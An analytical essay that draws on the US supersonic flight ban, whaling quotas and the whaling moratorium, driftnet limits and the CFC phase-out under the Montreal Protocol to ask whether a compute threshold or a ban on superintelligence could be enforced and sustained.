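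Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, flew its small XB-1 demonstrator faster than sound in January and February 2025 and reported that no boom reached the ground. It wants to build a 65- to 80-seat airliner called Overture. On 14 May, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to lift the ban. On 6 June, four months after Boom's last demonstration, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban, which had been in force for 52 years.

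Boom had no airliner in service, but it had a $500 million factory in North Carolina and had promised at least 1,781 jobs there. It hopes eventually to build 66 aircraft a year and sell them for $200 million each, which would bring in $13.2 billion annually. AviationPros' *Boom Supersonic-Friendly US Senate Bill Advances to Floor Debate* (2026) reports that the company is eligible for at least $116 million in state and local incentives but has so far hired few workers for the factory. The main Senate sponsor, Ted Budd, and his co-sponsor, Thom Tillis, both represent North Carolina. Another supporter, John Hickenlooper of Colorado, cited Boom's presence in his state as one of his reasons.

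Sponsors also appealed to national rivalry. Troy Nehls, who introduced the House bill, said it would ensure that "the United States, not China" led the next era of aerospace, according to AviationPros' *Supersonic Flight Bill Clears First Committee Step in US House* (2026). This made Boom something like a national champion, although it had not yet delivered an aircraft.

The FAA prepared its proposal after eight listening sessions in August 2025 with six manufacturers and two trade associations, which supported replacing the speed limit with a noise standard. No residents' groups took part. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reports that environmental and noise groups were already signalling opposition during the public comment period. Unlike the Oklahoma City residents who complained in 1964 about sonic booms they heard every day, these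 groups have to warn about flights that have not started, on behalf of people who mostly do not know they may be affected.

The FAA missed the executive order's 3 December 2025 deadline for repeal. It published its proposal on 2 July 2026 and took comments until 17 August. Meanwhile, the House passed its bill by voice vote on 24 March, and a Senate committee approved the companion bill on 22 July, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

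### From a speed limit to a pressure limit

The FAA would allow an aircraft to exceed Mach 1 if its boom raised the air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom raised it by about 2 pounds per square foot (Popular Science gives about 0.014 pounds per square inch), or about 18 times the proposed limit. An operator would have to convince the FAA, through measurements or modelling, that it could stay below the limit, but would no longer need permission for each test area or set of flights.

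The FAA expects the first aircraft to rely on Mach cutoff, so repeal would replace their legal speed limit of Mach 1 with a physical limit only a little higher. They still could not legally fly over land at Concorde's speed. On a 2,500-mile flight in still air, going from a typical airliner's Mach 0.85 to Mach 1.15 would save about 70 minutes. AviationPros reports a somewhat larger saving for Boom's airliner, at least 90 minutes across the country.

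NASA is working on another approach with its X-59 research aircraft, which has a very long nose and other features that keep the shock waves from merging, so that people should hear a soft thump instead of a bang. It first flew supersonic in June 2026 and had reached Mach 1.53 by late October, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026). NASA planned to measure its noise next, then fly it over selected communities to see how people react. Even if nobody minded the thump, the proposed rule would still exclude such an aircraft if the thump exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot.

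Peak pressure is a better proxy than speed for how much a boom annoys people, but it misses how suddenly the pressure rises, which also matters. The FAA acknowledges that it still lacks the data to set a tolerable level of boom, so it has set the limit near zero, much as it did in 1973. It chose 0.11 because two earlier studies, one by NASA and one of Concorde's booms in New England, indicated that the remaining noise at that level was no longer a noticeable boom.

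Popular Science objects that the government is lifting the ban before any community has tried out the new technology. This objection is weaker for Mach cutoff flights, which should be barely audible if operators can predict the weather well enough. It would matter a great deal if the FAA raised the limit to allow louder aircraft. The House bill would require the FAA to permit supersonic flight only where no boom reaches the ground, according to AVweb's *House Moves to Bring Back Civil Overland Supersonic Flight* (2026), and would hold takeoff and landing noise to the latest subsonic limits.

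Airlines could not use the new freedom immediately. The FAA has not yet set takeoff and landing standards for supersonic aircraft, and it does not expect manufacturers to apply for approval of a new design based on the first rule alone. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026), the FAA promised a second proposal later that year.

### Why the threshold lasted

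The supersonic ban shows that a government can maintain a performance limit for half a century in a large and profitable industry. This took little effort because the industry was not trying to exceed the limit. Drag rises steeply near Mach 1, so airlines had a strong reason to fly slower than that even where supersonic flight was legal. They competed on fares, routes and fuel consumption, and their jets cruise at about the same speed today as in 1973. AI developers compete largely on capability, which a ban on superintelligence would limit, so their ordinary progress would keep pushing them toward the limit.

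The pressure for repeal also began well before anyone had revenue to protect. A prototype, a nearly idle factory and a promise of jobs were enough to win over a president and the House of Representatives. Supporters of an early ban on superintelligence may therefore not be able to rely on the absence of sales to keep the opposition weak. However, Boom could demonstrate its answer to the original complaint in a few test flights, an advantage that a developer of superintelligence might lack.

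The FAA had always meant to reconsider the ban once aircraft could fly supersonic without a sonic boom reaching the ground. The ban therefore had a technical condition for lifting it, like the moratorium that the Statement on Superintelligence proposes. In the end, however, the president ordered the ban repealed by a fixed date, and the FAA had to write a noise standard to fit the order, though it still chose a strict one.

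## Whaling quotas and driftnet limits that ended in moratoria

Whalers and driftnet fishermen earned more with every whale or kilometre of net beyond their limits, whereas airlines had little wish to fly faster than sound. In both trades, governments first set partial limits and later ordered a halt. The driftnet case is especially useful because the European Union imposed a limit and then a ban on many of the same boats.

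### The Blue Whale Unit

In the 1930/31 season, 41 factory ships processed whales at sea in the Antarctic, each supplied by several catcher boats armed with explosive harpoons. These fleets killed more than 40,000 whales and produced 3.6 million barrels of oil, and the price of oil fell sharply. From 1932 the British and Norwegian companies agreed on catch limits. Sidney Holt writes in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* that the companies mainly wanted to support the price of oil, although they often talked about conservation. Holt was one of the scientists who advised governments on whaling in the 1960s, and he later campaigned against it.

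The companies counted their catches in Blue Whale Units. One unit equaled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, based roughly on how much oil each species yielded.

Governments later adopted the same unit. In 1944 they set an Antarctic limit of 16,000 units a season, about half the catch of 1937/38, and in 1946 they wrote it into the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, which created the International Whaling Commission. The three scientists who proposed the figure did not know how many whales there were. A Norwegian delegate later admitted that the limit was "just a bit too much".

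The convention let any government exempt itself from a new rule by objecting within 90 days. It also barred the Commission from dividing the catch limit among countries or ships, so all fleets shared the same 16,000 units until they ran out.

### Why a shared quota rewarded speed

Suppose 16 identical fleets share a quota of 16,000 units and each catches 10 units a day. The season lasts 100 days, and each fleet gets 1,000 units. Then one fleet adds catcher boats and takes 20 units a day. The season closes after 94 days, with about 1,880 units for that fleet and 940 for each of the others. The others have to add boats too. Once all 16 fleets have doubled their speed, the season lasts 50 days and each is back at 1,000 units, with far more boats to pay for.

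The real fleets behaved much like this. The number of catcher boats rose from 216 in 1949/50 to 270 two years later, and the season closed early each time because the fleets had filled the quota.

The race also favoured the largest whales. A boat that can catch three whales a day gets three units if they are blue whales, one and a half if they are fin whales, and only half a unit if they are sei whales. A gunner who spared a rare blue whale would probably have lost it to a rival. When blue whales became scarce, the fleets filled the quota with fin whales and then sei whales, so the total could look healthy while one species after another collapsed. Within a species, gunners also tended to pick the largest animals, which were often pregnant females.

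In 1962 the five countries that sent fleets to the Antarctic agreed on national shares, which they had to do outside the Commission. Shares removed much of the reason to race, but they came too late. The next season's limit was 15,000 units, but the fleets caught 11,306, and only Japan filled its share. Japan kept buying British, Norwegian and Dutch fleets, largely for the quotas that came with them, and often scrapped the ships or put them to other uses. The sales gave the departing companies some money for their quotas.

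The compute threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not start this kind of race, because one developer's training run does not use up anyone else's allowance. A cap on the whole industry's computing power would start one unless governments divided up the total first.

### Quotas above the scientific advice

The Commission repeatedly set limits above what its scientists thought the whales could support. The figures below come from Holt and are in Blue Whale Units. The catches are those that governments reported.

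| Season | Limit | Reported catch | Scientists' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949/50 | 16,000 | 16,059 | No reliable estimate |
| 1955/56 | 15,000 | 14,874 | 11,000 to 12,000 might be sustainable |
| 1963/64 | 10,000 | 8,429 | 2,500 from fin whales; no figure for sei whales |
| 1965/66 | 4,500 | 4,089 | About 2,500, unless governments bound themselves to further cuts |
| 1967/68 | 3,200 | 2,804 | 3,100 to 3,600 |

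By 1967/68 the limit was finally in line with the advice, but the fleets could not find enough whales to reach it.

The scientists were partly to blame in the early years. In 1954 they suggested 14,500 units as a first step, well above their own estimate, because they expected the Commission to reject a larger cut. The Dutch scientist disputed even that and insisted for years that nobody had proved a decline. The Netherlands had only one factory ship, so it could not adjust to a smaller quota by withdrawing some of its ships.

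After that, countries weakened the quotas mainly by using their right to object, which exempted them from a limit. If one whaling country objected, the others had to object as well or let it take the whales they had given up. In 1958 all five Antarctic whaling countries objected to a limit of 14,500, and the limit went back to 15,000. Norway and the Netherlands left the Commission the next year, though both later returned.

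In 1963 three independent scientists, including Holt, reported that blue and humpback whales were in danger of extinction. The Commission considered a limit of 4,000 units but adopted 10,000, which Japan and the Soviet Union had proposed. Holt explains that many members who wanted 4,000 voted for 10,000 because they expected the whaling countries to reject anything lower, and a rejection would have restored the old limit of 15,000. The next year the members could not agree on any limit. The United Nations' food agency warned that it would not help the Commission if the Commission used its research for "the more efficient destruction of the resource".

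In the 1970s the mathematician Colin Clark showed that whaling companies may have understood their own long-term interest well when they overhunted. Suppose a company could kill a whole stock of whales now for a profit of $100 million, or take a sustainable catch worth $4 million a year forever. If it can earn 8% elsewhere, killing the stock and investing the money brings in $8 million a year. Whales breed slowly, so even a company with no rivals could gain by wiping them out. Clark's argument is a good reason not to assume that an industry will protect its own future, or that ending competition would be enough to make it do so.

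### The catches that the Soviet Union hid

Soviet fleets partly evaded even these limits by underreporting their catches. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham reconstruct the fleets' actual catches from formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers. They estimate that the Soviet Union killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, about a third. In the Antarctic it reported killing 2,710 humpbacks but actually killed 48,721. About 25,000 humpbacks died in two seasons, 1959/60 and 1960/61, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close because so few were left.

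Production targets, more than profit, drove Soviet fleets to break whaling rules. Planners set the targets without considering whether there were enough whales to meet them, and crews that met them earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary. Planners often used one year's catch as the next year's target, so a large catch made the next target harder to meet. In 1966, government inspectors on one North Pacific fleet recorded that it had caught 4,391 of its 6,006 whales illegally. The inspectors explained that the fleet could not have met its target with legal catches alone.

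Those inspectors worked for the same government that set the targets. Norway proposed foreign observers in 1955, but the Soviet Union resisted for years, and the Commission did not put them on the ships until 1972. Large-scale illegal catches then stopped, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham, although some false reporting continued. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that Soviet crews still killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year of the scheme. They had to distract the observer for only about half an hour while they cut up an illegally caught whale.

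Ivashchenko and Clapham report that Japan also falsified data on the sperm whales it caught in the North Pacific, though on a smaller scale than the Soviet Union. Holt adds that scientists had long noticed suspicious measurements from several countries, with many whales just over the minimum legal length. Japanese refrigerated ships also collected meat from the Soviet fleets at sea, and Soviet officials later claimed that Japanese companies knew about the illegal catches. A government that treats its fleet as a national asset is a poor inspector of it, and the same problem could arise if each government inspected only its own AI companies.

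### How little was left by 1982

In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The Commission refused, and its scientists also opposed the halt because they thought each stock needed its own rules. But that year it abolished the Blue Whale Unit and began setting limits for each species. It later set zero limits for badly depleted stocks, banned factory-ship whaling of everything except minke whales in 1979, and ended sperm whaling in 1981.

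Meanwhile the Commission's membership had changed. Several countries had given up whaling but kept their votes, and others that had never hunted whales had joined to protect them. In July 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 Antarctic season and the 1986 coastal season. The motion needed three-quarters of the votes cast and passed with one vote to spare.

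By then the Antarctic industry consisted of one Japanese fleet, one Soviet fleet and a Japanese-controlled shore station in Brazil. Together they were allowed to catch between 6,000 and 8,000 minke whales a year. A minke weighs less than a tenth as much as a large blue whale. The worldwide catch had peaked at 91,783 whales in 1964, according to Inverse, and was below 20,000 in the early 1980s.

*Did regulation save the whales?* (Schneider and Pearce, 2005) suggests that economics saved the whales, not the moratorium. This accounts well for the industry's decline. Scarce whales cost more to find, vegetable oils had replaced whale oil, and most companies had left before 1982. But minke whales were still plentiful enough to hunt, and when the Commission cut the southern limit to about 4,000 for 1984/85, the three countries objected and kept the higher figure. The moratorium therefore stopped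 a small remaining industry that wanted to continue.

The clause also required a review by 1990. In 1994 the Commission accepted a method for calculating safe catches, but members never agreed on the inspection rules meant to accompany it, and the zero limits stayed. Many members had come to oppose whaling altogether, so better science could not settle the argument. The Statement on Superintelligence would similarly require both scientific agreement and public support before its prohibition ended, and the two may not come at the same time.

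### American pressure and Japan's exit

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium, so it did not bind them. Peru soon withdrew its objection. The United States used two of its laws to pressure Japan. One took away at least half of a country's right to fish in American waters if that country undermined the Commission's work, and the other let the president ban imports of its fish.

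Japanese boats were catching roughly a million tonnes of fish a year off the American coast, a catch worth far more than the whale meat. In November 1984, Japan agreed to end commercial whaling by 1988, and in return the United States agreed not to impose the penalty. Conservation groups argued that the penalty was compulsory, but in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government could choose whether to impose it.

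The threat worked only once, because by 1988 American boats had taken over most of the fishing in their own waters and the United States had almost no access left to withhold. Japan had given up commercial whaling but had started a new hunt under a clause in the whaling convention that let governments issue permits for scientific research. The convention required whalers to process these whales as far as practicable, so the meat could legally be sold. Japan took fewer than 300 minke whales in the first Antarctic season, and in 2005 it raised its target to about 850.

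In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme was not "for purposes of scientific research". Japan redesigned the programme and resumed with a smaller catch. In September 2018 the Commission voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan left the Commission on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, with a quota of 227 whales for the rest of the year. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic. Norway had resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its objection to the moratorium.

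The hunt lasted this long in Japan largely because the government paid for it. Subsidies kept the research fleet going when meat sales did not cover its costs, and politicians treated whaling as a national tradition. Even a small industry can therefore be hard to close if its government regards it as a national champion.

### Driftnets on the high seas

A driftnet hangs in the water like a curtain and moves with the current. In the late 1980s, boats from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan set nets of up to 50 kilometres each night to catch squid in the North Pacific, and other boats used driftnets to catch tuna further south. In 1990, observers on a sample of the Japanese squid boats counted tens of thousands of seabirds and sharks in the unwanted catch, as well as dolphins.

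Squid driftnetting was an active industry. Japan had more than 400 squid driftnetters, and South Korea and Taiwan had more than 100 each. The Japanese boats landed between 100,000 and 200,000 tonnes of squid in most years. At an assumed price of $1.50 a kilogram, a catch of 150,000 tonnes would have earned $225 million, or about half a million dollars a boat.

South Pacific countries feared for their albacore, a kind of tuna, and in November 1989 they agreed in Wellington on a convention against driftnets longer than 2.5 kilometres. A boat that has sailed thousands of kilometres can hardly cover its costs with so short a net, so the limit worked almost like a ban on the distant fleets while still allowing small coastal nets.

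A month later the United Nations General Assembly recommended a moratorium on large-scale driftnets on the high seas from mid-1992, except in regions that adopted effective conservation measures. Resolution 46/215, of December 1991, dropped the exception and called on countries to halve their driftnet fishing by 30 June 1992 and stop by the end of that year. The resolution was not legally binding. It did not define "large-scale", so governments generally used the 2.5-kilometre limit.

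The threat came from the United States, which could already ban fish imports from countries whose boats broke driftnet agreements, and Congress was considering stronger penalties. Japan announced in November 1991 that it would stop, and then co-sponsored the resolution with the United States. A 1992 law closed American ports to driftnet boats from offending countries and let the president extend import bans from fish to any product. (The 1987 ozone treaty itself contained trade restrictions, whereas these came from one country's legislation.) Japan was selling about $90 billion of goods a year to the United States, some 400 times the assumed earnings of its squid driftnetters, so no Japanese government would have risked its car exports to protect squid fishing.

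The three fleets stopped roughly on time. Some of the Japanese boats went on catching the same squid with jigs, lines of lures that crews lower under bright lamps. A few boats have since used large driftnets illegally, and coastguards still catch some of them.

### Europe's limit of 2.5 kilometres

The European Community adopted its own driftnet limit in January 1992, capping the combined length of a boat's nets at 2.5 kilometres. The limit took effect that June, though some French boats that fished for albacore in the Atlantic could use five kilometres until the end of 1993. A French net manufacturer, Mondiet, sued a shipowner who had cancelled an order because of the new rule, but the European Court of Justice upheld the limit.

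Many crews ignored the limit on driftnet length. Italy had more than 600 driftnet boats, mostly fishing for swordfish, and their nets were often ten kilometres long or more. These boats worked fairly close to home, where a short, legal net could still be profitable, so having a driftnet on deck was not in itself evidence of an offence. In the Atlantic, Spanish crews caught albacore with rods and lines and accused French, Irish and British boats of using illegal nets. In 1994 the Spanish crews seized a French boat and towed it into a Spanish port, claiming that its nets were too long.

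The European Commission proposed abolishing driftnets in 1994, but governments took four years to agree. In June 1998, fisheries ministers voted over French and Irish opposition to ban driftnets for tuna, swordfish and some other species from January 2002. Until then, each country had to limit how many boats could use them. Spain's rod-and-line fleet stood to gain from the ban because it already had a substitute for the nets.

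In 1996, after conservation groups won a case in a US trade court, the American government formally identified Italy as a country that used illegal driftnets. Italy faced possible import bans and promised to convert its fleet. From 1997 the Community and the Italian government offered owners and crews money to change their equipment or leave fishing, and the Community later offered similar help to several other countries.

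Most Italian owners accepted the money, but some kept their nets. For years after 2002, the conservation group Oceana photographed dozens of Italian boats with illegal driftnets, including some whose owners had taken the payments. Italian law still allowed a smaller driftnet, the *ferrettara*, for other fish, which gave crews a legal reason to have a driftnet aboard. Inspectors therefore had to check the net's measurements and the catch.

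French fishermen in the Mediterranean argued that their tuna net, the *thonaille*, was not a driftnet because it had a device that slowed its drift. In 2007 the EU adopted a definition that covered such nets. In 2009 the European Court of Justice found that France and Italy had failed to enforce the driftnet ban properly.

### Is a threshold harder to enforce than a ban?

Europe's 2.5-kilometre limit on driftnets probably gave crews a strong incentive to break it. A driftnet's catch grows roughly with its length, so a boat with a ten-kilometre net can catch about four times as much as one that obeys the limit. In a hypothetical case where the legal net earns €1,000 a night, the longer net would bring in an extra €180,000 over 60 nights. If the crew had a one-in-ten chance of a €20,000 fine, the expected penalty would be only €2,000. At those odds, no plausible fine for a small boat would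 deter a crew.

To prove that a driftnet exceeds the limit, inspectors must measure it, and it may be in the water, in the dark and in several pieces. Under a full ban on the nets, they only need to find one, and they can search while the boat is in port. This raises the chance of being caught, even if the fine is no higher.

The ban adopted in 1998 was weaker than that because it covered driftnets only for certain species. It worked much better than the threshold, since most of the Italian boats stopped using driftnets to catch swordfish, but this was partly because of the payments and the American threat. A ban on one kind of equipment may move the harm to another. In the Atlantic, some albacore boats switched to large trawl nets towed between two vessels, which also killed dolphins.

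On the high seas, by contrast, the 2.5-kilometre threshold worked well because hardly anyone wanted to fish with nets just under that length. AI developers would want to work just below a compute threshold, so they would be more like the Italian boats. Inspectors would find legal chips at a legal site and would have to work out how much training the developer had done on them. The draft treaty's rule against more than 16 H100s at an unmonitored site would be easier to enforce, because inspectors could count the chips.

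### Did the halts come only after the profits had gone?

For more than 20 years the International Whaling Commission failed to impose adequate limits on a large industry, and it adopted a moratorium only when few fleets remained. It had made deep cuts before then, from 10,000 blue whale units in 1963/64 to 4,500 two years later, but the fleets had already failed to catch as many whales as the higher limit allowed. Whaling therefore does little to show that governments can halt a flourishing industry. It is rather strong evidence that companies with a veto can delay a limit until it hardly matters.

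The driftnet fleets were still making money when they stopped. Squid catches varied from year to year but had not collapsed, and the Italian boats had a good market for swordfish. A ban can therefore stop an industry that is still profitable. But driftnet fishing was a tiny part of each country's economy, crews could switch to other gear, and the United States could threaten exports worth far more than the catch. A country that threatened sanctions to protect a ban on superintelligence would have much less leverage, because the other country's AI industry could be worth more to it than the trade it would lose.

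## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were a much bigger business than squid driftnetting. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, make insulating foam, propel hairspray and clean circuit boards. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC production, and over the next five years they strengthened the agreement to require a complete phase-out. This makes CFCs the leading case of an international ban on a product that was selling well.

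### What the business was worth

In 1986 chemical companies sold about 350,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 398,000 tonnes of CFC-12, the two most common types, according to UNFCCC's *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* and *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (both 2002). About 34% of the total went into foam, 30% into refrigeration and air conditioning, and 30% into aerosol cans, down from 58% in 1976. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but other uses grew enough that total sales in 1986 were almost the same as in 1976.

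The American chemical company DuPont was the largest producer. Smith (1998) puts its share in 1985 at half of the US market and 27% of the world market. But its CFC sales of about $600 million were only 2% of the company's revenue. Those sales and the 27% share imply a world market of about $2.2 billion, well below the $10 billion that Scher mentioned in his comparison with AI.

CFCs were not very profitable for DuPont either. Smith reports after-tax operating income of about 3% of sales in the early 1980s, which would be $18 million a year on sales of $600 million. The American aerosol ban had reduced demand, and factories were competing for too few orders. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade.

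The customers had much more at stake. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that equipment worth more than $135 billion in the United States needed CFCs to run. *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reported that all 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers made in American factories in 1987 used them. In 1975 a DuPont spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans and contributed $8 billion a year to the economy, though DuPont was fighting regulation at the time and had good reason to estimate high.

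### How the treaty limited production

The Montreal Protocol limited each country's total production and consumption and left governments to decide which uses to cut. McDonald (1989) explains in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* that users were too scattered to monitor, whereas few countries had producers. Proposed AI treaties take a similar approach when they regulate chips and training runs instead of AI users.

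The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. From July 1989, a country's consumption of five CFCs could not exceed its 1986 level. The limit would fall to 80% of that level in July 1993 and to 50% in July 1998. Production limits followed the same schedule, but UNEP's *Article 2A* initially allowed producers to exceed their 1986 output by up to 10% to supply developing countries.

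Governments weighted each chemical by its power to destroy ozone. A tonne of CFC-11 or CFC-12 counted as one tonne, a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8 and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6. McDonald gives Japan's shipments for 1986, which can stand in for its consumption:

29,401 (CFC-11) + 38,203 (CFC-12) + 0.8 × 63,578 (CFC-113) + 1,613 (CFC-114) + 0.6 × 130 (CFC-115) ≈ 120,000 weighted tonnes

Japan could therefore use about 120,000 weighted tonnes a year under the freeze, 96,000 after the first cut and 60,000 after the second. Giving up aerosols would have cut its use by only about 10% from the 1986 total. Cleaning, mostly of electronic parts, accounted for another 42%, so Japan could have met the final limit by ending both uses, without giving up any refrigerators. The European Community had an easier task, because aerosols alone made up 53% of its consumption of CFC-11 and CFC-12. The United States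 had already given up most of its aerosols, so it had to look for harder cuts.

The treaty also required regular reviews of the science, technology, environmental effects and costs. After a review, a two-thirds majority of members could tighten the schedule for everybody if they accounted for at least half of all members' consumption of the chemicals. Unlike whaling countries, a country that lost the vote could not exempt itself. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also lets any country adopt stricter rules of its own.

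Members used this power in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992. The table shows how their decisions changed Japan's allowance, in weighted tonnes.

| Year | 1987 schedule | After London | After Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 96,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| 1999 | 60,000 | 18,000 | 0 |
| 2000 | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |

After 1995, a developed country could still make or import CFCs for essential uses if the other members agreed. It had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and that no feasible alternative existed. Most exemptions were for asthma inhalers, until manufacturers developed CFC-free ones.

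### Bringing in countries that wanted more refrigerators

A ban in rich countries would have achieved little if factories had moved elsewhere. Under the treaty, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators. From 1993, exports to non-members counted as the exporting country's own consumption, according to the treaty text in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette. A member that shipped 1,000 tonnes to a non-member would have to use 1,000 tonnes less at home.

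Developing countries received a ten-year delay if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. China and India together had about 1.9 billion people, so at that limit they could have used 570,000 tonnes a year, about three-quarters of what the reporting companies sold worldwide in 1986.

China and India did not join at first. They pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for more than 90% of its CFCs. In London, rich countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of converting factories in developing countries. The fund began with a few hundred million dollars. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) gives the figure as $400 million. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries had to end their CFC use by 2010.

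The chemical companies protected their own interests in these talks. Developing countries wanted access to the technology for making substitutes, but the London agreement did not force companies to license it. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that large producers gained from the treaty and small producers, especially in developing countries, were the main losers.

### How DuPont changed its position

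In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, the gas that shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont and other CFC producers paid for research into the theory and asked lawmakers to wait two or three years for the results.

In 1975, DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making any CFC that "reputable evidence" showed to be a health hazard. *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace account, reports that a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman a few weeks later calling the ozone-depletion theory "a science fiction tale". The promise committed DuPont to little, because the company would decide which evidence was reputable.

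American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half before there was proof that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs. Activists probably helped, though it is hard to know how much. After a few hours of research, Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, guesses that protest raised the chance of the national bans of the late 1970s by 5 to 25 percentage points.

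In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending controls to other uses, and DuPont helped found an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The pressure on industry soon eased, because the Reagan administration disliked new regulation and the National Academy of Sciences reduced its estimate of future ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped spending money on substitutes.

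In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had been thinning sharply each spring. Nobody yet knew whether CFCs were the cause, but public concern revived. The next summer, two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. That September, DuPont announced it would support a worldwide limit.

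DuPont still wanted a limit, not a ban. In early 1988, when a group of senators asked it to stop making CFCs, the company replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. But in March an international scientific panel that included a DuPont scientist, Mac McFarland, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. Within a week, DuPont's managers decided to phase out CFCs completely.

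DuPont did not plan to stop making CFCs quickly, since it needed years to test alternatives for toxicity and build new plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In 1991, however, DuPont encouraged the EPA to speed up the phase-out, and President George H. W. Bush soon moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995. DuPont was still selling CFCs in 1995, when the US government asked it to keep supplying existing equipment.

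### Why DuPont moved

Maxwell and Briscoe give most weight to profit. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. It expected new substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs. Selling only 40% as much by weight at five times the price would have doubled its revenue. The substitutes were also difficult to make, so DuPont would have had fewer rivals. Dialogue Earth reports that the head of DuPont's CFC division spoke in 1988 of "a billion-pound market".

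DuPont's spending suggests that it had not already developed substitutes in secret, although European producers suspected it had. Smith finds that, relative to sales, DuPont spent less than half as much on substitute research as it did on research overall, and that this did not change until after the treaty. DuPont seems to have expected to develop substitutes before its competitors, even though it had hardly begun working on them.

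The profit argument also explains why DuPont wanted regulation. Customers would not pay five times as much for a new coolant while the old one remained on sale. A government limit on the old coolant could create a market for the new one, but it had to cover foreign producers too, or they would have kept selling the cheaper product.

The threat of American regulation helps explain the timing. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA and obtained a settlement requiring the agency to decide on domestic controls. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* argues that this gave the Reagan administration a reason to seek a treaty, because national rules alone would have put American companies at a disadvantage. This is the group's favorable account of its own lawsuit, but Maxwell and Briscoe independently report that a DuPont manager and the director of the Alliance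 thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted.

DuPont said it followed the science, and its chairman, Richard Heckert, said it did not hesitate once hard evidence appeared. Its March 1988 decision fits this account well, but its September 1986 change does not, since scientists had not yet established what was causing the ozone hole. Maxwell and Briscoe think the 1988 announcement only accelerated a plan that was two years old. That may go too far, because DuPont was still rejecting deep cuts weeks before the announcement.

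Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more credit to the official scientific and technical assessments, which settled questions that industry and environmentalists had argued about for years. Parson also stresses the role of the American negotiators, who demanded a 95% cut and held out for months against opposition at home and abroad. In Parson's account, DuPont's support helped but did not determine the size of the cut.

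Lawsuits were probably not a serious threat to DuPont, though some people have suggested that the company feared them. Its promise to stop production if evidence of harm appeared could have hurt it in court once that evidence existed. But a patient could hardly have proved that DuPont's gas had caused a particular skin cancer, and Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from company officials, do not list liability among DuPont's reasons.

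The most likely explanation combines these motives. The prospect of regulation made DuPont reconsider in 1986, the market for substitutes made a treaty attractive, and new evidence in 1988 moved the company from supporting a limit to supporting a ban. If so, to follow DuPont's example, an AI company would need to see evidence of danger, expect regulation and have something else to sell.

Falkner (2005) argues that CFC users also helped turn the partial cut of 1987 into a complete phase-out by converting to other technologies. Electronics companies, for example, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning rather than wait for DuPont's new solvent. This ruined the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

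### The comparison with Kyoto

Sunstein argues that the Montreal Protocol succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, failed because the American government compared its own costs with its own benefits. The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Even if the United States had acted alone, it would have gained $1,373 billion for the same cost.

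These estimates are open to question, and the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good. But even if the agency overstated the benefits a hundredfold, the true benefits would still exceed the costs. Prominent studies of the Kyoto Protocol at the time, by contrast, found that it would cost the United States more than the country gained.

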